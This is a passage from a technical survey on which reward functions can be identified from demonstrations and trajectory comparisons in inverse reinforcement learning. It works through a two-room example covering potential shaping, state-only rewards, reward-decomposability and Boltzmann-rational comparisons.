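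Some widely used algorithms implicitly restrict the choice of reward by assuming that the probability of a trajectory is proportional to the probability of its transitions times the exponential of its summed rewards. For a soft-optimal agent, this amounts to assuming that π(a|s) is proportional to exp f(s,a). The only members of the family that satisfy this have a value function that makes the future irrelevant to the choice of action, and the simplest case is a constant v. The reward is then log π plus a constant. Cao and colleagues conclude that many methods for inverse reinforcement learning tacitly treat the demonstrator as myopic, meaning that it considers only the immediate reward. This assumption is consistent with the data, since v can be anything, but the data provide no evidence for it.

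Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning trains a classifier to distinguish the demonstrator's transitions from those of an imitating agent, and trains the agent to fool the classifier. Kang finds that if the training succeeds completely, the score the classifier learns for each transition is again log π(a|s). Splitting that score into a reward and a shaping term requires further assumptions, including that the reward depends only on the state.

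Inverse reinforcement learning becomes plain imitation when the only candidate rewards are logarithms of policies. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* studies a standard method that looks for the reward under which the demonstrations fall least short of the best achievable total of reward plus entropy bonus. With log-policy rewards, that best total is zero for every candidate, so the shortfall is minus the summed logarithms of the probabilities that the candidate policy gives to the demonstrated actions. Minimising this is the same as fitting a policy to the demonstrations by maximum likelihood, even with finite data. A learner that returns log π has therefore learned how the demonstrator behaves but not why, and its reward may not predict what the demonstrator would do if the dynamics changed.

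### Why potential shaping by itself is too small

Ng, Harada and Russell had already shown that potential shaping preserves optimal policies. Theorem 1 does more than restate their result for noisy agents. In a remark after the theorem, Cao and colleagues explain that, for fixed transition probabilities, the potential-shaping terms do not cover all the state-action rewards that lead to a given policy.

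Within the state-action domain, ordinary shaping can only add a constant to the reward (see the previous section). In the two-room example, shaping the true reward therefore gives a one-dimensional set of rewards, while the set that fits the demonstrations is two-dimensional. None of the other rows in the table is the true reward plus a constant, so shaping cannot produce any of them from the true reward.

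Expected shaping supplies the missing dimension, but its effect depends on how often the door opens. If Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 1, expected shaping adds 0.4 to the reward for "go" from A when the door opens eight times in ten. It would add 0.25 if the door opened half the time and 0.5 if it always opened. A list of equivalent rewards is therefore valid for only one set of transition probabilities.

Expected shaping and ordinary shaping differ because transitions can be random. If each action in a given state had only one possible outcome, there would be nothing to average, and the two would coincide on every transition that can happen. Examples with deterministic moves, such as a token on a board, therefore don't show the difference.

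### When the reward may also depend on the next state

Since only the average over next states matters to a soft-optimal agent, a transition reward R fits the policy exactly when its average belongs to the family above, that is, when

Σ P(s'|s,a) · R(s,a,s') = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s'|s,a) · v(s')

for some v. Skalse and colleagues state the result in terms of transformations (their Theorem 3.3): the soft-optimal policy determines R up to potential shaping and next-state redistribution. Their proof starts from the fact that the action probabilities stay the same only if all Q-values in a state shift by a common amount. If the shift is B(s), the average rewards must have changed by B(s) − γ Σ P(s'|s,a) · B(s'). Shaping accounts for that change, and any remaining difference between the two rewards leaves the averages alone, which is what redistribution means.

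In the two rooms, six of the eight numbers in a transition reward stay free, for three different reasons.

| Reason | Free numbers | What may vary |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible transitions | 2 | The reward for ending up in the other room after "stay", once for each room |
| Redistribution | 2 | The split between success and failure of "go", once for each room: 1 more for success requires 4 less for failure |
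| Shaping | 2 | The values v(A) and v(B) |

In larger environments, redistributing reward among next states accounts for nearly all of the freedom. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses a grid of 36 cells with four moves. A state-action reward has 144 numbers, of which a soft-optimal policy determines 108 and leaves 36 free. A transition reward has 5,184 numbers, but the policy still determines only 108. Of the remaining 5,076, redistribution accounts for 5,040 and shaping for 36. The 5,040 overstates the problem because it includes impossible transitions, and most of the transitions on this grid are impossible. But whenever a move has at least two possible outcomes, the demonstrations don't determine how much the demonstrator values each one.

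Skalse and colleagues prove the same result for another type of noisy demonstrator, the Boltzmann-rational agent. This agent evaluates each action as if it would act optimally from the next step on, and chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exp(β·Q(s,a)), where β sets how reliably it picks the better action. The most likely action is therefore the best one, and the observer can calculate how far any other action falls short of it by dividing the difference between their log-probabilities by β. The average reward for an action is minus this shortfall, plus v(s) − γ Σ P(s'|s,a) · v(s'), where v is an arbitrary function of the state.

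Both kinds of demonstrator thus leave the same amount of ambiguity, although they don't in general leave the same rewards possible. With the true reward in the two rooms and β = 1, they behave identically. But suppose a demonstrator goes from A half of the time and stays in B nine times out of ten. An observer who assumes soft-optimal behaviour starts from log π, which is −0.693 for both actions in A. One who assumes Boltzmann-rational behaviour starts from a shortfall of zero for both. These starting points differ by 0.693 in A and by 0.105 in B. Expected shaping can't make up the difference, because if it adds the same amount to both actions in each room, it must also add the same amount in both rooms. No reward therefore fits this behaviour under both models, because the soft-optimal agent includes future entropy bonuses in a room's value and the Boltzmann-rational agent does not. The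 choice of demonstrator model thus matters as much as the choice of reward domain, and someone who gets it wrong will have an infinite set of candidate rewards that doesn't contain the true one.

### From policies to recorded behaviour

The results so far assume that the observer knows the whole policy. If the observer has only recorded trajectories, the rewards of unreachable transitions are also arbitrary. Skalse and colleagues prove that this is the only difference for both kinds of noisy demonstrator, because such demonstrators eventually try every action and so visit every reachable state.

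When states or actions are continuous, demonstrations leave out almost all of them. A driver who can turn the wheel by any angle will practically never turn it by exactly 12 degrees, so a reward of a million for that exact angle would not change the recorded driving. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accounts for this when it extends the identifiability result to very general state and action spaces. Two bounded rewards lead to the same distribution of soft-optimal trajectories if and only if their difference is expected shaping plus a function that is zero, with probability one, at every step the demonstrator takes. If the two soft-optimal policies must agree for every state and action, including those the demonstrator never encounters, the rewards can differ only by expected shaping.

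That theorem concerns tasks with a fixed number of steps and no discounting, where the reward and the potential may change from one step to the next and the potential is zero after the last. Kang states the corresponding result for endless, discounted tasks with finitely many actions and possibly continuous states. Neither version introduces a new kind of ambiguity. *Fast Rates* also derives a practical consequence for rewards that are weighted sums of given features, such as speed and distance to the car in front. The changes to the weights that behaviour can't reveal are the same whatever the true weights are, so an analyst can compute them at any trial set of weights without first finding the true ones.

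### Demonstrators who make no mistakes

The behaviour of a strictly optimal agent reveals much less. The previous section built rewards with the same optimal actions by picking any value for each state and letting the other actions fall short by any amount. Written as a formula, every such state-action reward is

f(s,a) = v(s) − γ Σ P(s'|s,a) · v(s') − d(s,a)

where the shortfall d(s,a) is zero for the optimal actions and positive for the others. The formula for soft-optimal demonstrators has λ log π(a|s) in the place of −d(s,a), and the observer knows that number because the agent sometimes takes the worse action and does so more rarely the worse it is. If the agent never errs, the observer knows only that d is positive.

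In the two-room example, the policy leaves v(A), v(B), d(A,stay) and d(B,go) undetermined. A state-action reward also has four numbers, so the policy doesn't determine any of them or reduce the dimension of the set of possible rewards. It only rules out rewards that violate either of two inequalities, one for each wrong action.

Skalse and colleagues call the corresponding changes to a transition reward optimality-preserving transformations. They write Ψ for the function v and require that the average of R'(s,a,s') + γΨ(s') over next states be at most Ψ(s), with equality exactly for the actions that were optimal under the original reward. This condition covers every such change. Every state has at least one optimal action, so Ψ(s) is the largest of those averages. Only the optimal value function of R' has this property, so the optimal actions under R' are those that attain the maximum, which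 are the original optimal actions.

The words "exactly for" depend on the theorem's assumption (3.2 in the paper) that the demonstrator's optimal policy is "maximally supportive", meaning that it takes every optimal action with positive probability. An action that the demonstrator never uses must then be worse than the ones it does use. But a real demonstrator may, out of habit, always take the left of two equally good paths, which is still optimal. An observer who allows for this can conclude only that unused actions are no better than the used ones, so d may be zero for them too.

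With this small relaxation, the zero reward fits any demonstrations, because all actions are then equally good in every state and whatever the demonstrator did was optimal. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that someone who learns the zero reward and then computes optimal behaviour from it will find that every policy is optimal, and so has learned nothing from the demonstrations. A soft-optimal demonstrator with zero reward would instead choose all actions equally often, so an action frequency of 0.609 rules out the zero reward.

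Even when ties are ruled out, the answer can be uninformative. Cao and colleagues mention another easy fit, which gives a positive reward for the action the demonstrator takes in each state and zero for any other. Like log π, this reward only describes the demonstrator's behaviour. They allow any positive amount, but the construction can fail if the amount varies between states. With a reward of 1,000 for going from A and 1 for staying in B, the agent would soon leave B to return to A and collect the 1,000 again. If the amount is the same in every state, the construction always works, because the demonstrator receives the largest possible reward at every step.

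Recorded trajectories of an optimal agent narrow down the reward even less, since the agent may avoid states that it could easily reach. Suppose every run starts in B and the agent stays there forever, so the observer never sees what it would do in A. Skalse and colleagues show that the rewards in such unvisited states are nearly arbitrary, except that they must not give the agent a reason to go there. Say that staying in B gives a reward of 1 per step, so that B is worth 2, and that A gives 100 per step, so that A is worth 200. Trying the door from B would lead to an expected future value of 0.5·(0.8·200 + 0.2·2) = 80.2. The agent still stays in B if the penalty for trying the door is more than 78.2. The recordings are therefore consistent with a high reward in A and a large penalty for trying the door, but also with a low reward in A and no penalty. A soft-optimal agent would sometimes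 go through the door however large the penalty, so the recordings would include its behaviour in A.

### Other kinds of randomness, and rules the demonstrator must obey

Soft-optimal behaviour is so much more informative because the agent uses every action, so each frequency determines a difference in Q-values. Randomness alone is not enough. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* replaces the entropy bonus with other terms that encourage an agent to vary its actions, and finds that the familiar result (identifying the reward up to expected shaping) can fail.

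The paper's example has a single state and two actions, with rewards 0 and 2. With the entropy bonus, the agent takes the better action with probability 0.88, and only a reward gap of 2 produces this frequency. A penalty equal to half the sum of the squared action probabilities also favours mixing, but when it replaces the entropy bonus, the agent takes the better action every time. The same would happen for any gap of 1 or more, so the observer learns only that the gap is at least 1. The paper's general theorem is that the reward of any action the agent gives zero probability can fall by any amount without changing the agent's behaviour.

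Rules that limit an agent's behavior have a similar effect, even if the agent has an entropy bonus. In a second example, the two actions again have rewards of 0 and 2, but a safety rule forbids the agent from choosing the higher-reward action more than three quarters of the time. The agent would choose it more often without the rule, so it chooses it exactly three quarters of the time. An observer who knows about the rule can conclude only that the gap between the rewards is at least log 3, or about 1.10. An observer who doesn't know about it will apply the standard formula to the observed frequencies, infer that the gap is exactly log 3, and exclude the true reward, which has a gap of 2.

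## Demonstrations when the reward depends only on the state

Infinitely many state-action rewards fit any policy that gives each action a positive probability, but there may be no state-only reward that fits it. An observer who assumes that the reward depends only on the state therefore has to ask whether any such reward fits the demonstrations and, if so, whether it is the only one. Cao and colleagues answer both questions for soft-optimal demonstrators. The observer needs the demonstrator's policy to determine whether a state-only reward exists, but can determine from the environment alone, before seeing any behaviour, whether such a reward would be unique.

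### Which policies a state-only reward can explain

An agent with a state-only reward gets the same immediate reward whatever it does in a given state. If it prefers one action to another, the reason must be where the actions lead. To turn this into an equation, take the formula for state-action rewards from the previous section:

f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s'|s,a) · v(s')

For f to depend only on the state, the right-hand side has to be the same for every action in s. The term v(s) already is, so for any two actions a and b the other terms must satisfy

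λ · [log π(a|s) − log π(b|s)] = γ · [Σ P(s'|s,a) · v(s') − Σ P(s'|s,b) · v(s')]

In words, the difference in log-probability between two actions must equal, up to the factor λ, the discounted difference in their expected next-state values. Cao and colleagues show in their Theorem 5 that a state-only reward fits the policy if and only if some function v satisfies this equation for every state and every pair of actions. Given such a v, the formula for f yields the reward, whichever action one puts into it.

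If two actions in a state have the same effect on the next state, the right-hand side is zero, so a soft-optimal agent with a state-only reward must take them equally often. For example, if the stairs and the lift always bring someone to the same floor by the next step, a state-only reward cannot explain why they take the lift nine times out of ten.

As in the first section, the log-odds of "go" must be 0.4D in room A and −0.4D in room B, but D is now v(B) − v(A). Some value of D satisfies both equations if and only if the two log-odds sum to zero. The observed log-odds, 0.444 and −0.444, do sum to zero, and they give D = 1.111.

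The reward follows from the formula for f. For "stay", the log-probability is 0.444 higher in B than in A, and the remaining terms contribute 0.5·D, so

r(B) − r(A) = 0.444 + 0.5·1.111 = 1

Using "go" instead gives −0.444 + 1.3·1.111, which is also 1. The observer has recovered the true difference between the rooms' rewards from the agent's choices, but not the level of those rewards.

### How a hidden cost shows up

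Suppose the agent dislikes trying the door and loses 0.2 each time it tries, in either room. An observer who has assumed a state-only reward doesn't know about this penalty. The penalty lowers the log-odds of "go" in both rooms, to 0.4D − 0.2 in A and −0.4D − 0.2 in B, which sum to −0.4 whatever D is. Solving for the agent's values as in the first section gives D = 1.16, so the log-odds are about 0.265 and −0.665. The agent goes from A with probability 0.566 and from B with probability 0.340, and no state-only reward produces both of these probabilities.

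Detecting this in recorded behaviour takes a fair amount of data. With 100 visits to each room, the sum of the estimated log-odds has a standard error of about 0.29, so a sum of −0.4 could easily be chance. With 10,000 visits each, the standard error is 0.03, and chance is an implausible explanation for the same sum.

The two rooms give only one condition to check, but larger environments give many more. In the previous section's grid of 36 cells and four moves, comparing three of the moves with the fourth in each cell gives 108 equations. The equations have 36 unknown values, but adding a constant to all of them changes none of the equations, so at most 35 numbers can be adjusted to fit. The policy therefore has to satisfy at least 73 independent conditions before any state-only reward fits it, so it is much less likely to pass by accident than in the two rooms.

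### When no state-only reward fits

For policies that fail the test, Cao and colleagues suggest choosing the v that comes closest to satisfying the equations, in the least-squares sense, and putting it into the formula for f. The resulting state-action reward still reproduces the policy exactly and, in some sense, depends on the action as little as possible.

With the hidden cost of 0.2, the equations give both 0.4D = 0.265 and 0.4D = 0.665, and the least-squares solution is the midpoint, 0.4D = 0.465. The resulting reward subtracts 0.2 for trying the door in each room and is 1 higher in B than in A, so it equals the true reward up to a constant.

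This success is luck. Suppose instead that trying the door carries a penalty of 0.4 in A and none in B. The log-odds become 0.149 and −0.549, which again sum to −0.4. Least squares again spreads the discrepancy evenly, so it assigns a penalty of 0.2 to each room and compensates by making B worth only 0.75 more than A. The sum of the log-odds determines the total penalty for the two attempts but not how it divides between the rooms. The even split is therefore a normalisation, and the observer should not read it as a finding about the agent.

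Another option is to require a state-only reward and accept an imperfect fit. In *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022) look for the reward whose soft-optimal policy makes the demonstrations most likely. Their algorithm alternates between slightly improving a policy for the current reward and adjusting the reward. If the reward is a table with one number per state, the adjustment raises the reward of states that the demonstrator visits more often than the current policy does and lowers the reward of states that the demonstrator visits less often. The method also allows rewards that depend on both state and action. Zeng and colleagues recommend these for efficient imitation and state-only rewards for transfer to new environments.

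For the agent that loses 0.2 at either door, with both rooms weighted equally, the best state-only reward makes B worth 1.04 more than A, which is close to the true difference. But under this reward the agent would leave A with probability 0.613 and stay in B with the same probability, whereas the real agent does so with probabilities 0.566 and 0.660, and more data will not remove these errors.

An algorithm that assumes the reward depends only on the state returns a state-only reward even if none fits the demonstrations. An observer who never compares the fitted policy with the observed one will not notice that the assumption was wrong.

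### What passing the test leaves open

As the second section showed, a state-only reward can fit perfectly even when the demonstrator's actual reward depends on the action. The two-room test detects only the sum of the penalties for leaving each room, so it misses penalties that cancel. Suppose leaving A carries a penalty of 0.2 and leaving B carries a bonus of 0.2. The log-odds are then 0.333 and −0.333. A state-only reward fits these perfectly, so the observer concludes that B is worth 0.75 more than A, although the true difference in the rewards for staying is 1.

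For every policy that passes the test, expected shaping provides alternative explanations in which the reward depends on more than the state, so the test can rule out the state-only domain but can't confirm it. An observer needs some other reason to assume that the reward depends only on the state, such as knowing that both actions take the same effort.

An observer who assumes the wrong discount factor can also pass the test. In the two rooms, the log-odds sum to zero whatever the discount factor is, but the reward computed from them depends on it. An observer who wrongly assumed a discount factor of 0.9 would conclude that B is worth 0.51 more than A, when the true difference is 1.

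A failed test is ambiguous too. It tests the reward domain, the assumed dynamics and the model of the demonstrator together, so failure alone doesn't show which of them is wrong. Suppose the reward is state-only, but the door sticks more from B's side, where "go" works with probability 0.6. The log-odds become 0.465 and −0.349, which don't sum to zero. An observer who believes that the door works equally well from both sides would therefore reject a correct assumption about the reward.

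### When only one state-only reward fits

Suppose v and v + κ both satisfy the equations, where κ is also a function of the state. Subtracting one set of equations from the other shows that, in every state, the expected value of κ at the next step, Σ P(s'|s,a) · κ(s'), must be the same for all actions. A constant κ always meets this condition. The policy determines a state-only reward up to a constant exactly when every κ that meets the condition is constant (Cao and colleagues, Corollary 3).

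The reason is that κ changes the reward in state s by

κ(s) − γ Σ P(s'|s,a) · κ(s')

If κ equals c everywhere, the reward changes by (1 − γ)c everywhere, so the rewards differ only by a constant. If κ varies, the reward changes by different amounts in the states where κ is largest and smallest. Where κ is largest, the change is at least (1 − γ) times its maximum, because the expected value of κ in the next state can't exceed that maximum. Where κ is smallest, the change is at most (1 − γ) times its minimum.

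The second section showed that the potential Φ must be constant across the two rooms, so the gap of 1 that the observer computed is the only one that fits the demonstrations.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an equivalent condition that a computer can check. It uses a matrix with one row for each state and each action other than a fixed reference action. Each row contains the differences between that action's next-state probabilities and those of the reference action. With n states, the reward is unique up to a constant exactly when the matrix has rank n − 1. In the two rooms, the rows are (−0.8, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.8). One is a multiple of the other, so the rank is 1, as required for two states.

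The check is less reliable when the observer has to estimate the transition probabilities. Rolland and colleagues warn that, for a similar condition, small errors can change the rank of a matrix. If "go" and "stay" had the same effects, all the true differences would be zero, but estimates from a finite record would differ slightly between the two actions, so the estimated rank would be 1 instead of 0.

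Corollary 3 also needs a discount factor above zero. Cao and colleagues allow zero, but an agent that ignores the future and has a state-only reward has no reason to prefer any action, so it takes all actions equally often, whatever the rewards are. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states this requirement explicitly in its version of the theorem, which covers deterministic transitions.

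### Linked states

When every action has a single certain outcome, two states x and y are linked if one action in some state leads to x and another action in that state leads to y. κ must have the same value in linked states. If x is linked to y and y to z, then κ has the same value in all three. An environment in which chains of these links connect all states is reward-decomposable, and κ must be constant there.

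Cao and colleagues show in their Corollary 4 that, with deterministic transitions, the demonstrations determine a state-only reward up to a constant if and only if the environment is reward-decomposable. The same holds with random transitions if, in each state, the number of actions with linearly independent next-state probabilities equals the number of possible next states. The two rooms meet this condition because each room has two possible next states and two actions that reach them with different probabilities.

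An environment can fail to be reward-decomposable even if the agent can get from any state to any other. Suppose one program controls two robot arms that alternate moves, and each arm has many possible positions. Every step from a left-arm state leads to a right-arm state, and vice versa. No state can lead to both kinds in one step, so no left-arm state is linked to a right-arm state.

With a discount factor of 0.5, add 1 to the reward in every left-arm state and subtract 2 in every right-arm state. Starting with the left arm, the return changes by

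1 − 0.5·2 + 0.25·1 − 0.125·2 + … = 0

When the right arm moves first, the discounted return changes by −2 + 0.5·1 − 0.25·2 + … = −2. Both sums are the same whatever the arms do, because the program can't influence whose turn it is. The returns of all actions in a state therefore change by the same amount, so the behaviour stays the same.

Any two amounts would work in place of 1 and −2, although Cao and colleagues use the general pattern of adding c on one side and subtracting c/γ on the other. For example, one could add 100 to every left-arm state and leave the right-arm states unchanged. Demonstrations still show which left-arm positions the program prefers over others on that arm, provided chains of links connect those positions, but they don't show how the two sides compare.

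The *Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the same example on a chequerboard, where every move takes a token to an adjacent square of the other colour. Adding a "stay" action removes the problem, because a token on a white square can then choose between white and black. Similarly, if one arm could pass and the other had to wait, the program could choose whose turn comes next, and its choices would reveal how it values the two sides.

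A related failure occurs when no transition leads into a state. Suppose every run starts in an entrance hall that leads to room A or room B, and the agent can't go back. The agent collects the hall's reward once, whatever it does, so its behavior is consistent with any value for that reward. The hall is not a possible successor of any state, so it has no link to the rooms. Kang therefore lists a separate coverage requirement that every state must be a possible next state of itself or another state.

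It is unclear how often realistic environments are reward-decomposable. *f-IRL* (2020), which presents a method for learning state-only rewards, calls the condition mild and states that its test environments can satisfy it. The *Primer* could not determine whether standard benchmarks, such as Atari games and simulated robots, satisfy it. For a small environment with known transition probabilities, the rank check determines whether the condition holds, even when the transitions are random.

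### Why links are not enough when outcomes are random

Fu, Luo and Levine introduced linked states in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the paper behind the adversarial method in the previous section. They call two states linked if some state can lead to both in one step, and they require a chain of links between every two states. In their proof, they derive the same equation for the change in the reward, which contains the expected value of κ at the next step. They then conclude that κ must be equal in all the states that can follow a given state.

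That conclusion holds when each action has one certain outcome. When outcomes are random, the equation requires only that the *expected* value of κ be the same for all actions, so κ itself may differ between the possible next states. Cao and colleagues note that the original condition is imprecise about the role of the actions and, on some readings, too weak. Corollary 4 therefore also requires enough different actions.

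The problem is clearest in an environment with a single action. If we remove "stay" from the two rooms, the agent can only "go". From A it may end up in either room, so A and B are linked and the environment is reward-decomposable. But the agent takes its only action with probability 1 whatever the rewards are, so there are no differences between actions to explain. Every κ therefore meets the condition, and r(A) and r(B) could be any numbers. The same would be true if the agent had several actions that all had the same effects.

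The same failure can occur when the agent has real choices. Suppose the state also includes the weather outside, which is sunny or rainy and stays the same with probability 0.7 at each step. From A in sunshine, trying the door can lead to any of the four combinations of room and weather, so all four states are linked. But the agent can't affect the weather, so if its reward in sunshine went up by 3 in both rooms, all its actions would gain equally and it would behave as before. We can still infer from its choices how much better B is than A in each kind of weather, but not how much it prefers sun to rain.

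There are four possible next states here and only two actions, so Corollary 4 doesn't apply. Rolland and colleagues prove more generally that if part of the state evolves independently of the actions and the rest of the state, then no number of demonstrators determines the reward up to a constant. They point out that such variables, typically customer demand and stock prices, are common in economics and finance.

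Kang describes what is missing in these cases as a completeness condition. The actions must change the next-state probabilities in enough different ways that only a constant κ can have the same expectation under all of them. The probabilities can depend on the action without meeting this condition, as in the room with the window, where "go" and "stay" lead to different rooms.

### What strictly optimal demonstrators reveal

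Ng and Russell, in their paper of 2000 on state-only rewards, considered a demonstrator who always takes an optimal action. Each choice shows only that the chosen action is at least as good as the alternatives. Since the immediate reward is the same for all actions, this means that for every other action a

Σ P(s'|s,a*) · V(s') ≥ Σ P(s'|s,a) · V(s')

where a* is the action the demonstrator takes in s, and V is the value of following the demonstrated policy. V is a weighted sum of the rewards, with weights that depend only on the policy, the dynamics and the discount factor. The conditions are therefore linear inequalities in the unknown rewards, one for each state and each action not taken.

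In the two rooms, the agent always goes from A and always stays in B. Its values are

V(B) = r(B) + 0.5·V(B)

V(A) = r(A) + 0.5·[0.8·V(B) + 0.2·V(A)]

The first equation gives V(B) = 2·r(B). Putting this into the second gives V(B) − V(A) = [r(B) − r(A)]/0.9. "Go" is at least as good as "stay" in A exactly when V(B) ≥ V(A), and "stay" is at least as good as "go" in B under the same condition. Both inequalities therefore reduce to

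r(B) ≥ r(A)

The demonstrations reveal that B is worth at least as much as A and nothing more. Even a gap of zero fits.

Even so, the state-only assumption helps here by ruling out the large penalty for trying the door. In the previous section, that penalty could keep an agent in B even though A's reward was far higher. With a state-only reward, the agent would go to A if A's reward were higher than B's. This holds even if every recorded run starts in B and the observer never sees what the agent does in A.

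The inequalities test the domain only weakly, because equal rewards in all states, like the zero reward in the previous section, fit any policy. If an agent always goes, from both rooms, B must be at least as good as A and A at least as good as B, so only equal rewards fit. An observer who believes that the agent has some reason for what it does would conclude that its reward depends on the action, for instance because it enjoys using the door, but an observer who allows for indifference can't tell whether it does.

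Ng and Russell used linear programming to choose one reward from the many that satisfy the inequalities. As Cao and colleagues describe it, the method selects the reward that separates the demonstrated policy most clearly from the alternatives. In the two rooms, it makes the gap between the rewards for B and A as large as possible, so the result depends on the range the observer allows. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, the method returns 1 for B and −1 for A, a gap of 2. Widening the range to between −10 and 10 increases the gap to 20, even though the demonstrations are the same.

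## Comparisons between trajectories

A demonstrator's reward affects the data only through the actions it favours. Someone who compares two trajectories judges everything that happened in them, including the results of luck. Comparisons can therefore distinguish between rewards that demonstrations can't. How much more they can distinguish depends on whether the person sees complete trajectories or fragments, and on what kind of mistakes the person makes.

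Skalse and colleagues work out which rewards can be identified from six kinds of data (Theorems 3.7 to 3.12). They let the reward depend on the whole transition, and they assume that people judge trajectories by their return, that data is unlimited, and that the discount factor is known.

### Reading off the reward of a single step

An empty fragment consists of a state and no steps, so its return is zero. The return of a one-step fragment is just R(s,a,s'). In a Boltzmann comparison, the log-odds are β times the difference in return, where β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Therefore

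log-odds of choosing the step over the empty fragment = β · R(s,a,s')

An analyst who knows β can divide by it to get the reward. With β = 1, a person with the original two-room reward chooses one step of staying in B over no step 73 percent of the time. The log-odds of that frequency are 1, which is the reward for being in B.

The same method works for every possible transition, so Boltzmann comparisons of fragments determine all rewards except those of impossible transitions (Theorem 3.8), which make up 2 of the 8 rewards in the two rooms. They also determine how a reward is split between the success and the failure of "go", which demonstrations never do.

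Comparing fragments of different lengths also works, and it avoids asking someone whether they would rather watch one step or nothing, which may be an odd question. For example, staying in B for two steps has a return of 1.5 and staying for one step has a return of 1, so the log-odds of preferring the longer fragment are 0.5, the discounted reward of the extra step.

### Why mistakes are informative

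If B's reward were 3 instead of 1, a person who never errs would still always prefer a step in B to no step, so their choices reveal only the order of the rewards. A person who makes Boltzmann errors would choose the step in B 95 percent of the time instead of 73, so the frequency of their mistakes reveals the size of the reward.

How much noisy comparisons reveal about the reward depends on the type of mistake people make. Someone who picks the worse trajectory one time in ten, whatever the options, reveals no more than someone who never errs. Skalse and colleagues caution that their results for noisy comparisons rely heavily on the Boltzmann model of mistakes and on unlimited data.

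When outcomes are random, knowing only how a person ranks them may not be enough to identify the best action. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which an agent can play safe, for a reward of 0, or take a bet that it is equally likely to win or lose. Losing gives a reward of −10, so the bet is worth taking if winning gives 11 but not if it gives 9. In both cases, a person who makes no errors ranks winning first, playing safe second and losing last.

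Boltzmann comparisons would distinguish 9 from 11, but with β = 1 the person would wrongly choose safety over a win only about once in 8,000 comparisons for 9 and about once in 60,000 for 11. An analyst would need a very large data set to measure such rare mistakes.

An errorless ranking of fragments determines the reward function more precisely in some environments than in others (Theorem 3.10). In the betting example, any positive reward for winning and any negative reward for losing fit the ranking. At the other extreme, the ranking determines the reward of every possible transition up to a positive scale factor, because ties between fragments fix the ratios between rewards. For example, suppose an environment has one state and two actions, which give rewards of 1 and 1.5. With a discount factor of 0.5, taking the second action once ties with taking the first action twice, so every reward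 function that fits the ranking must keep the ratio of 1.5.

Ties also help identify the rewards in the two-room example. Every possible step from A ties with the empty fragment, so its reward must be 0. The steps from B tie with each other and beat the empty fragment, so they all have the same positive reward. Only the size of that reward and the rewards for the two impossible transitions remain undetermined.

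Another way to learn sizes without relying on mistakes is to ask about lotteries, which are probability distributions over trajectories. In the betting example, one could ask whether the person prefers playing safe to an even chance of winning or losing. In the two rooms, going from A to B at once and staying there has a return of 1, doing so one step later has a return of 0.5, and staying in A forever has a return of 0. If a person is indifferent between the second trajectory and a coin toss between the other two, its return must be halfway between theirs. Preferences over all lotteries determine returns up to the choice of a zero point and a unit, by a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern.

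### Complete trajectories

Potential shaping lowers the return of a complete trajectory by Φ(s₀), where s₀ is its first state. If people report returns as numbers, shaping goes undetected only if Φ is zero in every possible initial state (Theorem 3.7). Boltzmann comparisons depend only on the difference between two returns, so shaping goes undetected whenever Φ has the same value in all those states (Theorem 3.9).

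Potential shaping is the only change to the rewards of reachable transitions that goes undetected. To see why, suppose a change lowers the return of every complete trajectory by the same amount k. For any reachable state s, fix one way of reaching it. The change affects the steps before s by a fixed amount, so the rest of k must come from the steps after s, however the run continues. The return from s onwards therefore falls by an amount Φ(s) that depends only on s. Comparing the returns before and after a single step from s to s' shows that the reward for that step changed by γΦ(s') − Φ(s), which is potential shaping.

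The table shows what each kind of data leaves open for a transition reward in the two rooms when every run starts in A.

| Data | What stays open | Free numbers out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann comparisons of fragments | Impossible transitions | 2 |
| Errorless ranking of fragments | Impossible transitions and scale (more in some environments) | 3 |
| Numerical returns of complete trajectories | Unreachable transitions, and shaping with Φ = 0 in all starting states | 3 |
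| Boltzmann comparisons of complete trajectories | Unreachable transitions, and shaping with equal Φ in all starting states | 4 |
| Preferences over lotteries of complete trajectories | The same, and scale | 5 |
| Errorless ranking of complete trajectories | At least the same as for lotteries | At least 5 |

Skalse and colleagues leave the exact answer for the last row as an open problem.

### Unknown noise and equal lengths

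If the analyst doesn't know β, the data determine only the product of β and the reward. For example, a reward of 1 with β = 1 gives the same comparison probabilities as a reward of 3 with β = 1/3. This adds an unknown scale factor to the ambiguity in the rows for Boltzmann comparisons, but the factor does not affect how the reward ranks policies.

Comparing only fragments of the same length also loses information. Adding a constant c to every reward changes the return of every n-step fragment by the same amount, so the choices between those fragments stay the same.

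In an endless, discounted task, only this constant is lost. Let d be a change to the reward that alters the return of every n-step fragment by the same amount. Shifting a fragment one step along a trajectory drops its first step and adds a new one at the end. Since both fragments' returns change by the same amount, d at the dropped step must equal a fixed number K plus γⁿ times d at the added step. If M is the largest value of d, then M ≤ K + γⁿM, so M is at most K/(1 − γⁿ). By the same argument, the smallest value is at least K/(1 − γⁿ), so d is constant. In the two rooms, equal-length comparisons of fragments therefore leave 3 numbers free, or 4 if β is also unknown.

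The constant is harmless in such a task, but it can change which behavior is best when the agent can end the task. Knox and colleagues consider an agent that receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches a goal. Adding 2 to every reward makes each step worth 1, so the agent does best by never reaching the goal. They report that this problem arose dramatically in their experiments, and suggest that it may partly explain why researchers often force all runs of a task to have the same length.

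Knox and colleagues also show that error-free comparisons of equal-length fragments can fail to reveal the best action even when nothing is random. Suppose an agent can leave a building at once, at a cost of 10, or take a longer way out with two steps of equal cost. The longer way is better if each step costs 4 and worse if each costs 6. But a person comparing single steps would prefer a step from the longer way to the immediate exit in both cases, so the answers are the same. Comparisons of single steps can't reveal the discount factor either, because a single step has no later rewards to discount.

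### What shaping can still do in a smaller domain

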